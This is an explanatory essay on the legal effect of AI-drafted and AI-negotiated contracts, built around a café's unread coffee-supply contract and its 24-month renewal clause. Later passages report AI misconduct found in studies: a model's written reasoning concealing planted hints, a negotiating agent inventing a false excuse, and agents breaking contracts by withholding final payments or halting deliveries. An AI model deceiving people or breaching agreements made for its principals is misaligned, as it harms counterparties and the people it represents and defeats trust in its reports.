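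Models sometimes favour conventional terms even when a contract's details point elsewhere. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, the models' answers shifted towards the new text, but less than the researchers thought they should. In another test, on 145 contracts, models had to write the missing provision themselves, which is closer to drafting. A model acting as grader marked their answers correct 53% of the time when they had only a description of the dispute, and 61% when they also had the contract.

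Drafting differs from these tests in ways that could make the problem smaller. The experiment was about what particular parties had agreed, whereas a chatbot asked to draft a contract might choose terms that protect the user. The user can also rule out the usual term by asking for something else. And usual terms are often good. An ordinary late-payment clause, for example, would easily fall within Llewellyn's blanket assent.

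The café's deal may have been unusual in that it was supposed to end. "For one year" can mean that the commitment stops in December, or that the first of several terms lasts a year. If supply agreements usually renew, a model that follows the usual pattern will use the second meaning. This would explain the renewal but not its 24-month length, since a renewal twice as long as the first term is hardly standard. The length looks more like an unlucky pick or a mixture of patterns.

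### Contracts that fit no transaction

Mik argues that language models produce "contractual deepfakes", documents that look like contracts but may not suit anyone's deal. Her standard is the "viable contract", one that fits both the transaction and the law that governs it. Delivery terms for 100 tonnes of coconuts won't work for an underwater cable, even if they are grammatical and enforceable. Nobody can test a contract before signing it the way programmers test code by running it.

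For some time, AI models have been able to produce legal drafting that looks professional, and people without legal training are likely to mistake that look for quality. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, asked law students to judge legal work by five AI models and one junior lawyer. On the drafting task, 61% of the students thought that a human had written the work of Claude 3, a model from 2024, and the same share thought so of the lawyer's work. The task concerned a consumer's complaint about an insect in a drink, so the result doesn't show whether the model could write a suitable contract, only that its drafting looked professional.

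Mik bases her case on two claims, one of which is that models can't reason. She illustrates it with a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. But when the other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea!", because it has never seen a coconut. Mik concludes that a system trained on text can imitate legal language but can't apply the law to a problem.

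The claim that models can't reason has not held up. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that specialists had failed to prove for decades, which they could not have done by repeating common phrases. The masking experiment also counts against the claim, because the models' answers changed when the researchers changed the deal. Skill in mathematics doesn't guarantee a good supply agreement, but Mik can't rule one out by arguing that models can't reason.

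She also claims that a model lacks the context of the transaction, however well it reasons. Suppose the café's lease runs out in 14 months. A contract that could last three years is then a serious risk, but a model given only the owner's 20 words can't know about the lease. A lawyer given the same 20 words wouldn't know about it either, but would normally ask questions before drafting. A chatbot can ask questions too, though an owner who wants a document quickly may tell it to draft the contract without them.

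Mik doubts that longer instructions would solve the problem. She thinks describing a deal fully might take more words than the contract itself, and that models overlook material in the middle of long instructions. This may be true of a shipping contract or the sale of a company, but it is much less persuasive for the café, where "no commitment after December" would have been enough.

She also recommends adapting a template instead of generating a new document. A law firm's template usually comes from contracts that senior lawyers have already reviewed, and any change to it is easy to see. A generated contract has no such history, so someone has to check every line. A template helps most when the person signing doesn't intend to read the contract at all. If the café owner was going to sign unread anyway, a trade association's standard form would have been safer, because other people would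 already have found some of its faults.

### How AI drafts compare with lawyers' drafts

A fair comparison has to account for lawyers' mistakes too. In a LegalBenchmarks.ai test reported by LawSites (2025), 13 AI tools and a group of in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience completed 30 drafting tasks. LegalBenchmarks.ai used automated scoring and expert reviewers to judge whether each draft was accurate and legally adequate.

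The lawyers' drafts passed 56.7% of the time and the AI tools' drafts 57% on average. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3% and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one task out of 30. The weakest tool scored 44%. Products built for lawyers were slightly less reliable than general chatbots. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools took seconds.

The National Law Review criticized the survey of lawyers in the same report, but the drafting test doesn't depend on that survey. The test's more important limits are that it used few tasks and that the researchers rated their difficulty as only junior to middle level. The models tested are also more than a year old, and current ones probably do better.

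On these figures, about 43% of first drafts were inadequate whether a lawyer or an AI tool wrote them. But a lawyer's first draft usually goes to a colleague, a client or the other side's lawyer before anyone signs it, whereas the café signed its first draft unrevised, so the figures don't show that the signed contracts are equally good.

The lawyers were better than the AI tools at working out what a client wanted, combining information from several documents, and avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side. Clause 31, which the owner's own software drafted, is this kind of concession. The tools were more dependable in routine work. When one task called for a 10% penalty, every tool reproduced the figure correctly, but one lawyer typed 9%.

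The legal AI vendor Harvey reports a similar pattern in its own tests, where lawyers made one-off slips, such as swapping the buyer and the seller, and its models did not. Harvey has a commercial interest in the result, and its tests covered reading contracts, not writing them.

In tasks with high legal risk, specialized AI tools added an explicit warning to 83% of their drafts, and general chatbots added one to 55%. The lawyers added none, although some may have expected to raise the problem in conversation. A warning helps someone who signs without reading only if it appears in the chat beside the draft, where they might see it without opening the contract.

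Other tests measure how much of a task a model completes. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of Harvey's legal benchmark in which the best general model met about 83% of the individual criteria.

The 83% figure does not mean that 83% of the jobs were fit to use. If a contract had to meet ten criteria and the model had an independent 83% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 16% of the time. Failures tend to cluster in the same drafts, so the true figure would probably be higher, but a draft can score well and still contain a serious mistake.

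*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper on a Japanese legal model, reports a test closer to the café's situation. Models wrote whole contracts from a term sheet, a short list of agreed points, and the test measured whether each point appeared correctly in the draft. The paper's own model scored 0.829 out of 1, the best result for an openly available model, though on only six contracts. It scored 0.240 at finding the points a reviewer should raise about existing clauses. A model can apparently be fairly good at putting agreed points into a contract and still be poor at spotting what is wrong with one.

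### Common errors

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, looked at what goes wrong in individual clauses. They had four lightweight models, which are cheap and fast enough for high-volume work, write nearly 8,900 clauses of 22 types, using requests that targeted 34 kinds of failure. They scored each clause on nine aspects of quality and graded it by its worst score, because a well-written clause is still useless if it is illegal.

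About 24% of the clauses were ready to use and 17% were generally safe. Another 36% were ambiguous or risky, and 23% were problematic or possibly unenforceable. Only seven clauses fell into the most dangerous category. The models differed widely, with 43% of GPT-5.4 Nano's clauses ready to use but only 9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's.

These numbers probably make AI drafting look worse than it is, because the requests targeted known weaknesses, the grading rule was strict, and stronger models than those tested were available. Three AI models did most of the grading, people checked about a tenth of the clauses, and no lawyers drafted the same clauses for comparison. The study is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often they occur.

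- **Omissions.** Some limits on liability left out the usual exceptions, such as fraud. One clause provided only that the parties would resolve disputes "appropriately", without naming a court, a procedure or a governing law.
- **Wrong law.** Adapting a clause to a particular country's rules was one of the weakest areas. Mik suggests a reason, which is that older law fills more of the training text. England's highest court revised the rule on penalty clauses in 2015, but lawyers had spent a century drafting under the previous one. A tool that looks up current law can reduce this problem.
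- **One-sided terms.** Clauses for consumer contracts often shifted too much risk to the customer, through broad disclaimers or a right for the business to change the terms by itself. These clauses had the highest share of problematic results, at 27%.
- **Inconsistency.** Some clauses on intellectual property contradicted themselves about who owned jointly developed work. Internal coherence was otherwise among the models' strengths, but testing clauses one at a time can't show whether clause 4 of a long contract agrees with clause 31.

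Lawyers make all these errors too. Mik quotes an English judgment that calls inconsistencies "the everyday stuff of contract and of commerce". A reliable error rate for signed contracts is hard to find, because most faults are noticed only if the parties get into a dispute.

### Errors that reading cannot reveal

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) divides the mistakes in AI-assisted legal drafting into errors of commission, which appear in the text, and errors of omission, where something is missing from it. Clause 31 is an error of commission, so the owner could have found it by reading the contract. If the draft had instead left out the café's right to cancel after repeated late deliveries, nothing in the text would have shown that the right was missing.

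A checklist or a good template will show that a standard clause is missing from a contract, so the article goes too far when it argues that the only way to find an omission is to do the work again. The argument is right about terms specific to one deal, which appear on no checklist. To notice that one of these is missing, the owner has to remember what the parties agreed and look for it in the contract.

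A Dutch marriage case shows how easily people can miss an omission in AI-drafted text. A couple in Zwolle asked a friend to conduct their wedding in April 2025. According to DutchNews' *Dutch couple are “not married” due to ChatGPT speech fail* (2026), the friend used ChatGPT to write a speech with a lighter tone. The speech left out the declaration Dutch law requires, that the couple would fulfil the duties of marriage. Arab News' *Dutch couple’s marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026) dates the court's ruling on the marriage to 5 January 2026. The couple argued that they had intended to marry whatever the wording, but the court held that there was no marriage without the declaration.

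AI's role is disputed. NL Times (2026) reports that the couple, who have since remarried, deny that anyone used ChatGPT. Whoever wrote the speech, the friend delivered it and the couple went home believing they were married. An omission usually does less harm to a contract than it did to this Dutch wedding, because a court can often supply a term that the parties left out.

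## What an AI-written clause means when nobody read it

If the dispute over clause 31 went to court, a judge would normally try to work out what the parties meant by it. At the end of their article on the masking experiment, Arbel and Hoffman explain why that may be impossible for a contract drafted by AI. People who negotiate make trade-offs that shape the wording, so a reader can often infer a hidden term from the visible ones. Nobody made a trade-off that led to clause 31. Agency law, which covers acting through representatives, can explain why the owner is responsible for text that a tool produced. But Arbel and Hoffman point out that it offers no way to decide what a clause means when the person it binds never read or thought about it.

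Courts have long interpreted clauses that one side never considered. *Contra Proferentem* (Boardman, 2006) describes boilerplate as a private conversation between drafters and courts that leaves out the consumer. An insurer's lawyers usually know what they meant by a policy, but in the café contract nobody on the drafter's side considered the clause either.

The owner and the roaster may have agreed to be bound by whatever text the model produced, much as contracts often adopt an outside document by reference. Hoffman (2026) accepts this explanation for easy cases but doubts that it fits every real case. Even where it fits, it explains only why the text binds the parties, and a judge still has to decide what the text requires. Toomey, in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, doubts that language agreed between systems without minds means anything, but in variants 1 and 2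 two people signed the document, and courts have rules for reading signed documents.

### Which rules of interpretation still work

When nobody has read a clause, the rule that works best is the one that gives words their ordinary meaning. Under section 202 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, reproduced with the official comments in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, words that have a generally prevailing meaning keep it unless the parties showed a different intention. A judge can apply this rule to "24 months" without knowing who wrote it. Models also learn words from the way people use them, so a common word in a generated clause is unlikely to have an unusual meaning.

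Some of the finer rules depend on assumptions about how people write. Under section 203, specific terms outweigh general ones, partly because people tend to pay closer attention when they write something exact. Clause 31 specifies 24 months and 90 days, but nobody paid attention to either number. Courts also presume that no term is superfluous, since people rarely agree to terms without a reason. The comments relax this presumption for standard forms, which may contain terms that suit only some of the deals they are used for. A judge could sensibly relax it for generated text too.

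Mik notes that English courts consider the quality of the drafting when they weigh a document's literal words against a more sensible reading. A judge is more likely to look past the literal words of a clumsy home-made contract, but an AI-generated one looks professional, so the judge may wrongly assume that the parties took care over its wording.

A judge must also give great weight to the parties' main purpose, if the judge can find one. In one of the Restatement's examples, a divorced father agrees to pay $1,200 a year for his son until the boy enters college, and $2,200 a year during college. The son finishes school at 19 and goes into the army. If the main purpose was to pay for the son's upkeep and education, the father owes nothing for the years of military service, even though the literal words cover them.

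The purpose of the owner and roaster's deal was a year's supply of coffee, but neither of them had a purpose for clause 31. A court can therefore use the deal's purpose to choose between two readings of the clause, but it would learn nothing by asking what the clause was for. It probably can't use the deal's purpose to remove the clause altogether. The father's payments still had substantial effect after the court had narrowed them, whereas ending the café's commitment in December would leave clause 31 with no effect.

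Earlier conversations matter in American law because, under section 201, a meaning that both parties shared prevails. In one Restatement example, a written contract promises a man $25,000 for "valuable services" out of a company's profits, but the two parties had agreed orally before signing that the money was a gamble, "double or nothing". A court should read the document that way. The owner and the roaster shared an understanding of "one year" but had none about clause 31, so section 201 helps only with the words they had talked about. English courts generally don't use negotiations to interpret a contract, though they do consider them when someone asks the court to correct the document.

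The most useful rule for the owner may be that separately negotiated terms outweigh standard ones, because "one year" is among the few terms the parties settled themselves. If the agreement "ends after twelve months" under clause 4 of the draft, that clause conflicts with clause 31, and the negotiated term should prevail. But if clause 4 sets a twelve-month term "subject to clause 31", the clauses don't conflict and the rule doesn't apply, so wording that nobody chose could leave the owner owing $48,000.

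The parties' conduct after signing can also show what a contract means, whoever wrote it. If the owner knew about the renewal and accepted monthly deliveries into the following spring without objecting, a court would give that conduct great weight. A single delivery in January wouldn't be enough, because the rule covers only repeated performance.

The doctrine of reasonable expectations still partly applies. The test in section 211(3) depends on whether the supplier had reason to believe the signer would have refused the term, so it works in variant 2 even if no human composed the term. Where the contract has a gap, section 204 lets a court supply a reasonable term. Under its comments, courts should apply community standards of fairness when the parties agreed on nothing, rather than imagine a negotiation that never took place. A judge can do this just as well for a generated contract.

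### Who counts as the drafter

Contra proferentem, the rule that courts read an unclear term against the party who drafted or supplied it, is the hardest of the tools to apply. It doesn't affect clause 31, because the clause is clear. The clause would be unclear if the AI had instead written, "If neither party gives notice, this agreement continues for 24 months." That could mean 24 more months, costing $48,000, or 24 months in all, which would add only 12 months and $24,000.

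Janzen, in *When AI Becomes a Drafter of Contracts*, observes that an AI can't testify about what it intended, and that a contract written by AI has no drafter unless courts treat the person who typed the prompt as one. Janzen found no court ruling on a contract drafted solely by AI.

The AI company is the easiest candidate to exclude. A court uses the rule to choose between the two parties' readings, and the company isn't a party and loses nothing whether the renewal lasts 12 months or 24.

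Treating nobody as the drafter in variant 2 would let suppliers avoid responsibility for unclear terms by generating them with AI. A court would read an unclear sentence against the roaster if the roaster's lawyer had written it, but not if the roaster had generated the same sentence.

The wording of the rule also suggests that the user counts as the drafter. Under section 206 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, courts generally prefer the meaning that works against the party "who supplies the words or from whom a writing otherwise proceeds". *Ambiguities Should Be Construed Against the Drafter* (2016), a guide to Missouri law, confirms that the rule applies to a party who adopted and submitted the language, even if that party didn't compose it.

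In variant 2, then, the roaster is the drafter and the unclear renewal adds twelve months. The owner had no voice in preparing the document, the situation *Construction Against the Draftsman* describes in its account of New York's rule. California courts apply the rule with particular force to take-it-or-leave-it contracts, according to Justia's *CACI No. 320. Interpretation*. Courts in both states use it only after other methods have failed to settle the meaning.

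In variant 1 the same reasoning makes the owner the drafter, and the unclear sentence could cost the owner an extra $24,000. The owner's best reply comes from *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina case. Adams was developing an office park on land leased from Joyner, and would owe higher rent retroactively if he hadn't developed all of it by 30 September 1980. By then the last lot had water and sewer lines but no building. Joyner thought "developed" required buildings, while Adams thought it meant lots ready for building. The trial judge ruled against Adams as the drafter and awarded Joyner $93,695.75.

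The appeal court held this was wrong. Both sides knew the property business and had negotiated the provision closely, and nothing showed that Adams had chosen the words. The court sent the case back for the judge to decide whether either party knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant.

The appeal court also explained that the rule exists because a party who chooses the words has probably looked after its own interests, is more likely to know where the wording is uncertain, and may have left it obscure on purpose. These reasons don't fit the owner, whose software wrote a clause that helped the other side. Both parties could have checked the draft, the owner before sending it and the roaster before signing it. The owner probably still counts as the drafter under Section 206, but a court has good reason to settle the meaning by other rules first. The negotiated "one year" and the purpose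 of the deal both favour the shorter extension, so the court may never need to apply contra proferentem.

If the owner and the roaster had written the prompt together, both would have supplied the text and the rule would not apply.

Horton, in *Flipping the Script*, justifies the rule differently, as a way to give mass-produced terms the same meaning for everyone who signs them. This reasoning fits a roaster who uses one form for 200 cafés. It gives little reason to apply the rule against a roaster who generates a new agreement for each café, because there is no shared text to interpret uniformly.

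Parties can also try to exclude the rule. *Nice Try* (Laster and Adams, 2017) describes contracts filed with the American securities regulator that include a clause against construing ambiguities against the drafter. A model trained on such contracts may add the same clause to a coffee agreement. In variant 2, the owner could then lose the rule's protection through a second unread clause that the roaster hadn't thought of either.

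### When the document goes wrong

Mik describes three ways a generated contract can fail after the parties sign it without review. In one, the text may contain so many meaningless or contradictory provisions that no one could perform it. The parties then have no contractual document and must prove their agreement by other means. The café might manage this, since the parties agreed on the price and duration by handshake. In the United States, even a muddled document might serve as the signed record required for a sale of this size.

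A generated contract may also be enforceable but fail to match the deal, as the café's does. Or it may look plausible but contain gaps and conflicts that only a close reading reveals. A court then has to decide how much it can repair. The table sets out the four main repairs in English law and applies them to the renewal. American courts have similar remedies.

| Repair | What the court does | What a party must show | Clause 31 |
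|---|---|---|---|
| Severance | Strikes out a provision | The provision is void or meaningless, and the contract works without it | Unavailable, because the clause is lawful and clear |
| Implied term | Adds a term the parties left out | The contract needs the term to work in business | Unavailable, because the document already covers renewal |
| Corrective interpretation | Reads the words as if someone had corrected them | Something has plainly gone wrong with the wording, and the right correction is clear | Doubtful |
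| Rectification | Changes the document to record what the parties agreed | The parties shared an intention that the document fails to record by mistake | Possible |

Courts can substantially correct a contract's wording by interpreting it. *Chartbrook v Persimmon Homes* (2009) concerned a developer's formula for an extra payment to a landowner. Shaw-Mellors, in *Rectifying Rectification*, reports that the landowner's reading produced £4,484,862 and the developer's £897,051. The lower courts accepted the landowner's reading, but the House of Lords preferred the developer's. Lord Hoffmann saw no limit to the "red ink" a court may use when the wording has clearly gone wrong.

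It must also be clear what the words should have been, and in clause 31 it isn't. A 24-month renewal of a one-year deal is odd, but some businesses would want it, and a reader can't tell whether "24" should be "12", whether the renewal should run month to month, or whether the clause should have been left out.

Mik thinks clear text that makes no commercial sense is the hardest to repair, and the cases support this. In *Arnold v Britton* (2015), leases of holiday chalets in Wales set a yearly service charge that started at £90 and rose by 10% a year, so it would pass £550,000 by 2072. The Supreme Court enforced the leases as written. Courts don't rewrite contracts to rescue people from imprudence, and Mik considers it imprudent to sign a generated contract without a thorough review.

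The number of faults matters too. A court may strike out one provision or supply one missing term, but Mik expects judges to be reluctant to make a dozen repairs, because at some point they would be writing the contract for the parties. A document with enough small faults may be treated like one that never made sense.

### Proving that the document is wrong

Rectification suits the café best because it corrects a document whose words are perfectly clear. Shaw-Mellors sets out what a party claiming a shared mistake must prove in England:

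- the parties had a common intention about a particular matter in the document;
- they expressed it outwardly to each other;
- they still had it when they signed;
- by mistake, the document does not reflect it.

Latham & Watkins' *English Court of Appeal Confirms Proper Test for Common Mistake Rectification* explains that the Court of Appeal's test in *FSHC v GLAS* (2019) depends on whether the parties already had a binding contract. If they did, the court compares the document with that contract, judged objectively. If they had only a shared intention, the court asks what each of them actually intended.

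The facts of *FSHC* are encouraging for the café owner. In 2012 a parent company was supposed to give its lenders security over a loan, and in 2016 its lawyers noticed that it hadn't. The company signed two deeds to supply the missing security. Neither side realized that the deeds also imposed other, much heavier obligations on the company. The trial judge found that both sides had meant the deeds only to provide the security. The courts removed the extra obligations, even though well-advised businesses had signed without noticing them.

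American law is similar. Section 155 of the Restatement allows reformation when both parties are mistaken about a document's contents or effect, unless the change would unfairly affect outsiders, such as someone who bought rights under the document in good faith. As with other mistakes, careless reading doesn't usually bar the claim.

The owner still needs evidence of an earlier agreement that contradicts clause 31. A court presumes that a signed document records the agreement, and rectification corrects the record without changing the bargain, so the judge needs to know what the correct wording would be. Proof that nobody discussed renewal isn't enough. Nobody discussed interest on late payments or spoiled deliveries either, and striking out everything the parties hadn't discussed would remove most of the 6,000 words.

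The result could depend on a single message. Suppose the roaster had emailed, "A year at $2,000 a month, then," and the owner had replied, "Agreed." The roaster could argue that this fixed the first term and left open what would follow, so clause 31 adds to the deal without contradicting it. If the roaster had instead written, "A year at $2,000 a month, and in December we'll decide whether to carry on," the parties would have agreed that any extension needed a new decision, and an automatic renewal would plainly contradict that.

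With only the shorter email, the owner would have to argue, as the company did in *FSHC*, that both sides meant the document only to record the one-year deal. The argument is too broad in that form, since people who ask for a written contract expect some supporting terms in it. But they can expect a clause about spoiled deliveries without expecting another two years of purchases. If the roaster admits that it didn't expect the extra two years either, the owner has a good case. A merger clause in the draft shouldn't defeat that case, because courts generally hear evidence of earlier dealings when a party claims that the document records the deal incorrectly.

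### The owner's prompt

The owner also has the prompt, which asked for "coffee at $2,000 a month for one year". Because it is dated and was written before any dispute, it helps to show that the owner intended a one-year deal and still did when the AI wrote the document, although the roaster never saw it.

That is a serious weakness where the parties had no earlier contract. The law firm Wiggin explains that each party must have had the same intention and understood from their communications that the other shared it. An instruction the owner gave only to a chatbot can't show this. If private instructions were enough, anyone could change a signed contract by producing a note the other side had no chance to answer. Where the handshake had already made a contract, the court judges that contract by what passed between the two people, so the prompt is again only supporting evidence.

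The owner's prompt may be valuable as supporting evidence. According to an article on JD Supra, detailed records made during negotiations become more important when courts look for what the parties actually intended. If the roaster's email mentions one year and the owner's prompt, typed an hour later, does too, the roaster will find it harder to argue that the owner had agreed to a longer term.

The roaster's own prompt would be better evidence. In variant 2, suppose the roaster had typed, "Write up our deal with the café, one year, $2,000 a month." The roaster would then have difficulty claiming to have wanted a renewal all along, and the prompt and the emails together could prove a shared intention. The owner would probably have to get the prompt through the exchange of documents in a lawsuit.

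If the roaster had always assumed that the contract would renew automatically, as its contracts with other cafés do, then the two sides had no shared intention for the contract to record, and the owner's prompt can't create one, however clear it is.

### Instructions as the main evidence of intention

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that if people no longer write the clauses, their prompts may become the best expression of what they want, and may serve as "the new parol evidence". Parol evidence is evidence from outside the written contract, such as earlier conversations.

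A judge looking for something that a human meant would naturally start with the prompt, because the owner wrote and understood its 20 words but not the contract's 6,000.

The main objection to giving prompts priority over the signed document is that the law judges agreements by what the parties communicated, and a prompt is usually closer to a private thought than to a message. Suppose the owner's prompt called for one year and the roaster's, in another chat, called for three. Relying on the prompts would produce two conflicting intentions and no way to choose between them, while the signed document at least gives both parties the same text. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, fears that AI could make such deadlocks more common. The textbook example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, a nineteenth-century dispute about cotton on a ship called *Peerless*, when two ships of that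 name were making the same voyage.

Prompts also leave out most of what a contract covers. Even on duration, the owner's "for one year" is as ambiguous as the handshake. If it were treated as the main evidence, the parties would be disputing the meaning of one short text instead of another.

People can also edit or delete chats, or run the same request five times and keep only the version that suits them. If courts gave prompts great weight, careful users would start writing them for a future judge, with lines such as "make sure this is fair to both sides". Better records would reduce the tampering. Hoffman describes timestamped, signed logs of what someone told an AI agent to do and what the agent committed to, and thinks suppliers of these systems have nearly solved that problem.

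*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes record-keeping further by proposing a design for clauses that software can enforce. A drafting tool suggests clauses from a curated library, and the parties or their lawyers review each one. The signed document makes the approved clauses final and records where each suggestion came from. Both sides hold this record, so it isn't private and is hard to change later. But the design depends on people reviewing each clause, which the owner and the roaster didn't do.

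Even a reliable record of the instructions doesn't show why the model wrote what it did. Hoffman distinguishes the two, and doubts that a trustworthy account of the model's reasons exists for most current models. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, planted hints changed the answers of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the model's written reasoning mentioned the hints only about a quarter of the time. A chatbot's answer in court could also change from day to day. Its later explanation therefore deserves almost no weight as evidence, though the prompt deserves some.

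Companies may prefer to keep prompts, logs and AI reasoning out of court. Hoffman has drafted a merger clause that says these materials are not part of the contract and can't be used to interpret it. The clause makes exceptions for purposes such as proving fraud, checking that the record is genuine, and deciding whether an agent had authority, but it has no express exception for correcting a shared mistake. If a chatbot copied such a clause into the café's agreement, the roaster could cite it to try to exclude the owner's prompt, even though the owner had never read the clause.

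On balance, prompts are most useful as evidence of the few terms that people chose themselves, especially when the prompts match what the parties told each other. For the other terms, a court has to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text and on what is reasonable.

### Contracts that name a model to interpret them

Arbel and Hoffman also suggest that the parties could decide in advance how a court should use AI to interpret their contract. Under a "choice of model" clause, a court facing a dispute about an unclear or missing term would first look to what a named model infers from the rest of the agreement, following a procedure the parties have specified. They compare this with contracts that name a dictionary for disputed words or adopt an industry's standard definitions, which courts generally respect. They accept that some courts might not enforce a clause that selects a method of interpretation.

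Arbel and Hoffman would read a model's name without a version number as including its successors, so parties who want the version that existed at signing would have to specify it in the clause. Naming several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiment on 119 contracts, a panel that needed a strict majority also gave no answer for eight.

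A party that offers a model's answer in court should have to disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and any tools or outside information the model could use. The other side could then run its own query on the same contract. The judge might find that one side's prompt had steered the model towards the answer that side wanted.

Such a clause could also change what a contract's silence means. Sensible parties would run the chosen model before signing to see how it would fill each gap. If both like the prediction and leave the gap alone, they have in effect adopted the model's answer. But one party may dislike it and keep quiet to avoid losing the deal. Arbel and Hoffman think courts would need to tell these situations apart, perhaps by examining how the parties used the model during drafting.

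All this assumes that the parties study their contract more carefully than most people do now. For the café, a choice-of-model clause would do little about clause 31, which is present and clear. It could settle the meaning of the version worded "continues for 24 months", but perhaps badly, since the model might repeat the assumption that supply contracts renew, which put the renewal into the draft. Arbel and Hoffman would not use models to interpret one-off deals like this unless the parties had asked for it in the contract. If the chatbot had added the choice-of-model clause itself and neither side had read it, it would be hard to say that the parties had asked for a model to interpret their deal.

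## Terms negotiated by AI agents without human review

In variant 3, the café owner and the roaster each tell an AI agent to arrange a year's supply of coffee. The two agents exchange messages overnight and agree on 6,000 words of terms, including clause 31. Deliveries begin on Monday. The owner has not signed the text, clicked on it or seen it, so the roaster has no signature on which to base a duty to read. To collect the $48,000, the roaster must show that the agent's acts count as the owner's, or that the owner accepted the contract afterwards.

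### How AI agents bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded people's belongings without asking them to approve the deals. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents with $100 each then bargained with one another in the office's chat system. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

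Anthropic also ran three practice markets with the same people. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price in these markets was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

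The people with the weaker model didn't notice. They gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as the others did, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to its prices. The participants were volunteers from a company that sells AI models, and they were trading used goods, so the size of the gap may not carry over to supply contracts. But a café owner who never sees the negotiation is even less likely to notice a poor bargain than someone who can inspect a used bicycle.

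The agents also made mistakes because they had little information about the people they represented. One bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. Another falsely told its counterpart that it had been busy moving into a new home. Such an invention is harmless when two people are arranging an afternoon with a dog, but in a business negotiation it could amount to a misrepresentation.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) describes a task much closer to the café's. A customer's agent and a supplier's agent had up to 50 rounds to negotiate a catering contract. The contract would run for eleven weeks while ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The researchers paired three leading models in every combination, in six environments with different levels of uncertainty, and repeated each negotiation three times. Of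 the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract.

About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. In the four easier environments, every pairing of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. In one of the two most uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings did. None of the agents added clauses for events such as a short delivery unless the researchers told them to.

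The agents did worse than a simple concession rule, which starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline approaches. The target in round *t* is:

*m* + (*s* − *m*) × (1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*))

Here *s* is the opening target, *m* is the least the side would accept, *T* is the last round, and *β* controls how quickly the side concedes. Suppose the roaster first aims for a profit of $600 a month and would settle for $200. If *β* is 1, the target halfway through is $400. Under this rule, the agent accepts any offer worth at least that much to the roaster, and otherwise proposes a contract worth slightly more.

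The gap between the rule and the models widened as the environments became more uncertain. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because the researchers ran it with many settings and plotted the best results. Labs have since released stronger models. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that writes fluent contracts also negotiates good terms.

An agent might also bargain harder for some clients than for others. In *Artificial Incompetence?*, Snell asked GPT-4 Turbo to advise a tenant on 30 ordinary clauses from a commercial lease, changing only the description of the tenant. The model scored each clause from 0 (accept it) to 100 (renegotiate it), and Snell averaged its five most likely answers, weighted by their probabilities. On average, the scores were 4.0 points higher for a small company than for an individual, 3.0 higher for a large company, and 3.7 higher for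 a nonprofit. On one clause, the small company's score was 39 points higher than the individual's.

This is weak evidence of a bias. The average differences are small, Snell didn't test whether they were statistically significant, and the model is several generations old. The model also had to answer with only a number, whereas an agent in a real negotiation can reason about the clause first. If the effect exists in current models, an owner could perhaps avoid it by describing the café as a business.

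### Breaking the contract afterwards

An agent that can negotiate a supply contract may also have the power to carry it out by placing orders and making payments. Sajja and Zimmermann tested how AI models carry out deals, using 180 ready-made contracts and 4,860 simulated performances. When the counterparty kept its side of the deal, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

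GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract most often. As the customer, it typically waited until the supplier had delivered everything and then withheld the last payment. Claude Opus 5, as the supplier, broke the contract in 42% of games. In one example, it kept delivering until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, and then stopped. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches.

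The agents' instructions explain much of this. The researchers had told them only to get the best result for their side, in a game with no courts and no reputation to lose. The rate fell to between 3% and 13% when the researchers told the agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same counterparty again. The agents also earned less, which might tempt some businesses to leave those instructions out.

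If the café's agent withheld December's $2,000 because the coffee had already arrived, the owner would be in breach of a contract they had never read, because of a decision they had not made. The roaster would sue the owner, since it can't sue the agent. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Revilla and Saenz (2025) also hold the company responsible for errors by negotiation software.

### Negotiation software in use

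Large companies have used negotiating software for several years, mostly for a few terms at a time. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), a Harvard Business Review article, explains why Walmart began using it. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms. Often nobody had negotiated these terms, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than better terms were worth.

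In a pilot, Walmart's chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it approached, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got an average of 35 days to pay. Of the suppliers interviewed after a successful negotiation, 83% said the system was easy to use, but this figure excludes suppliers who did not reach agreement.

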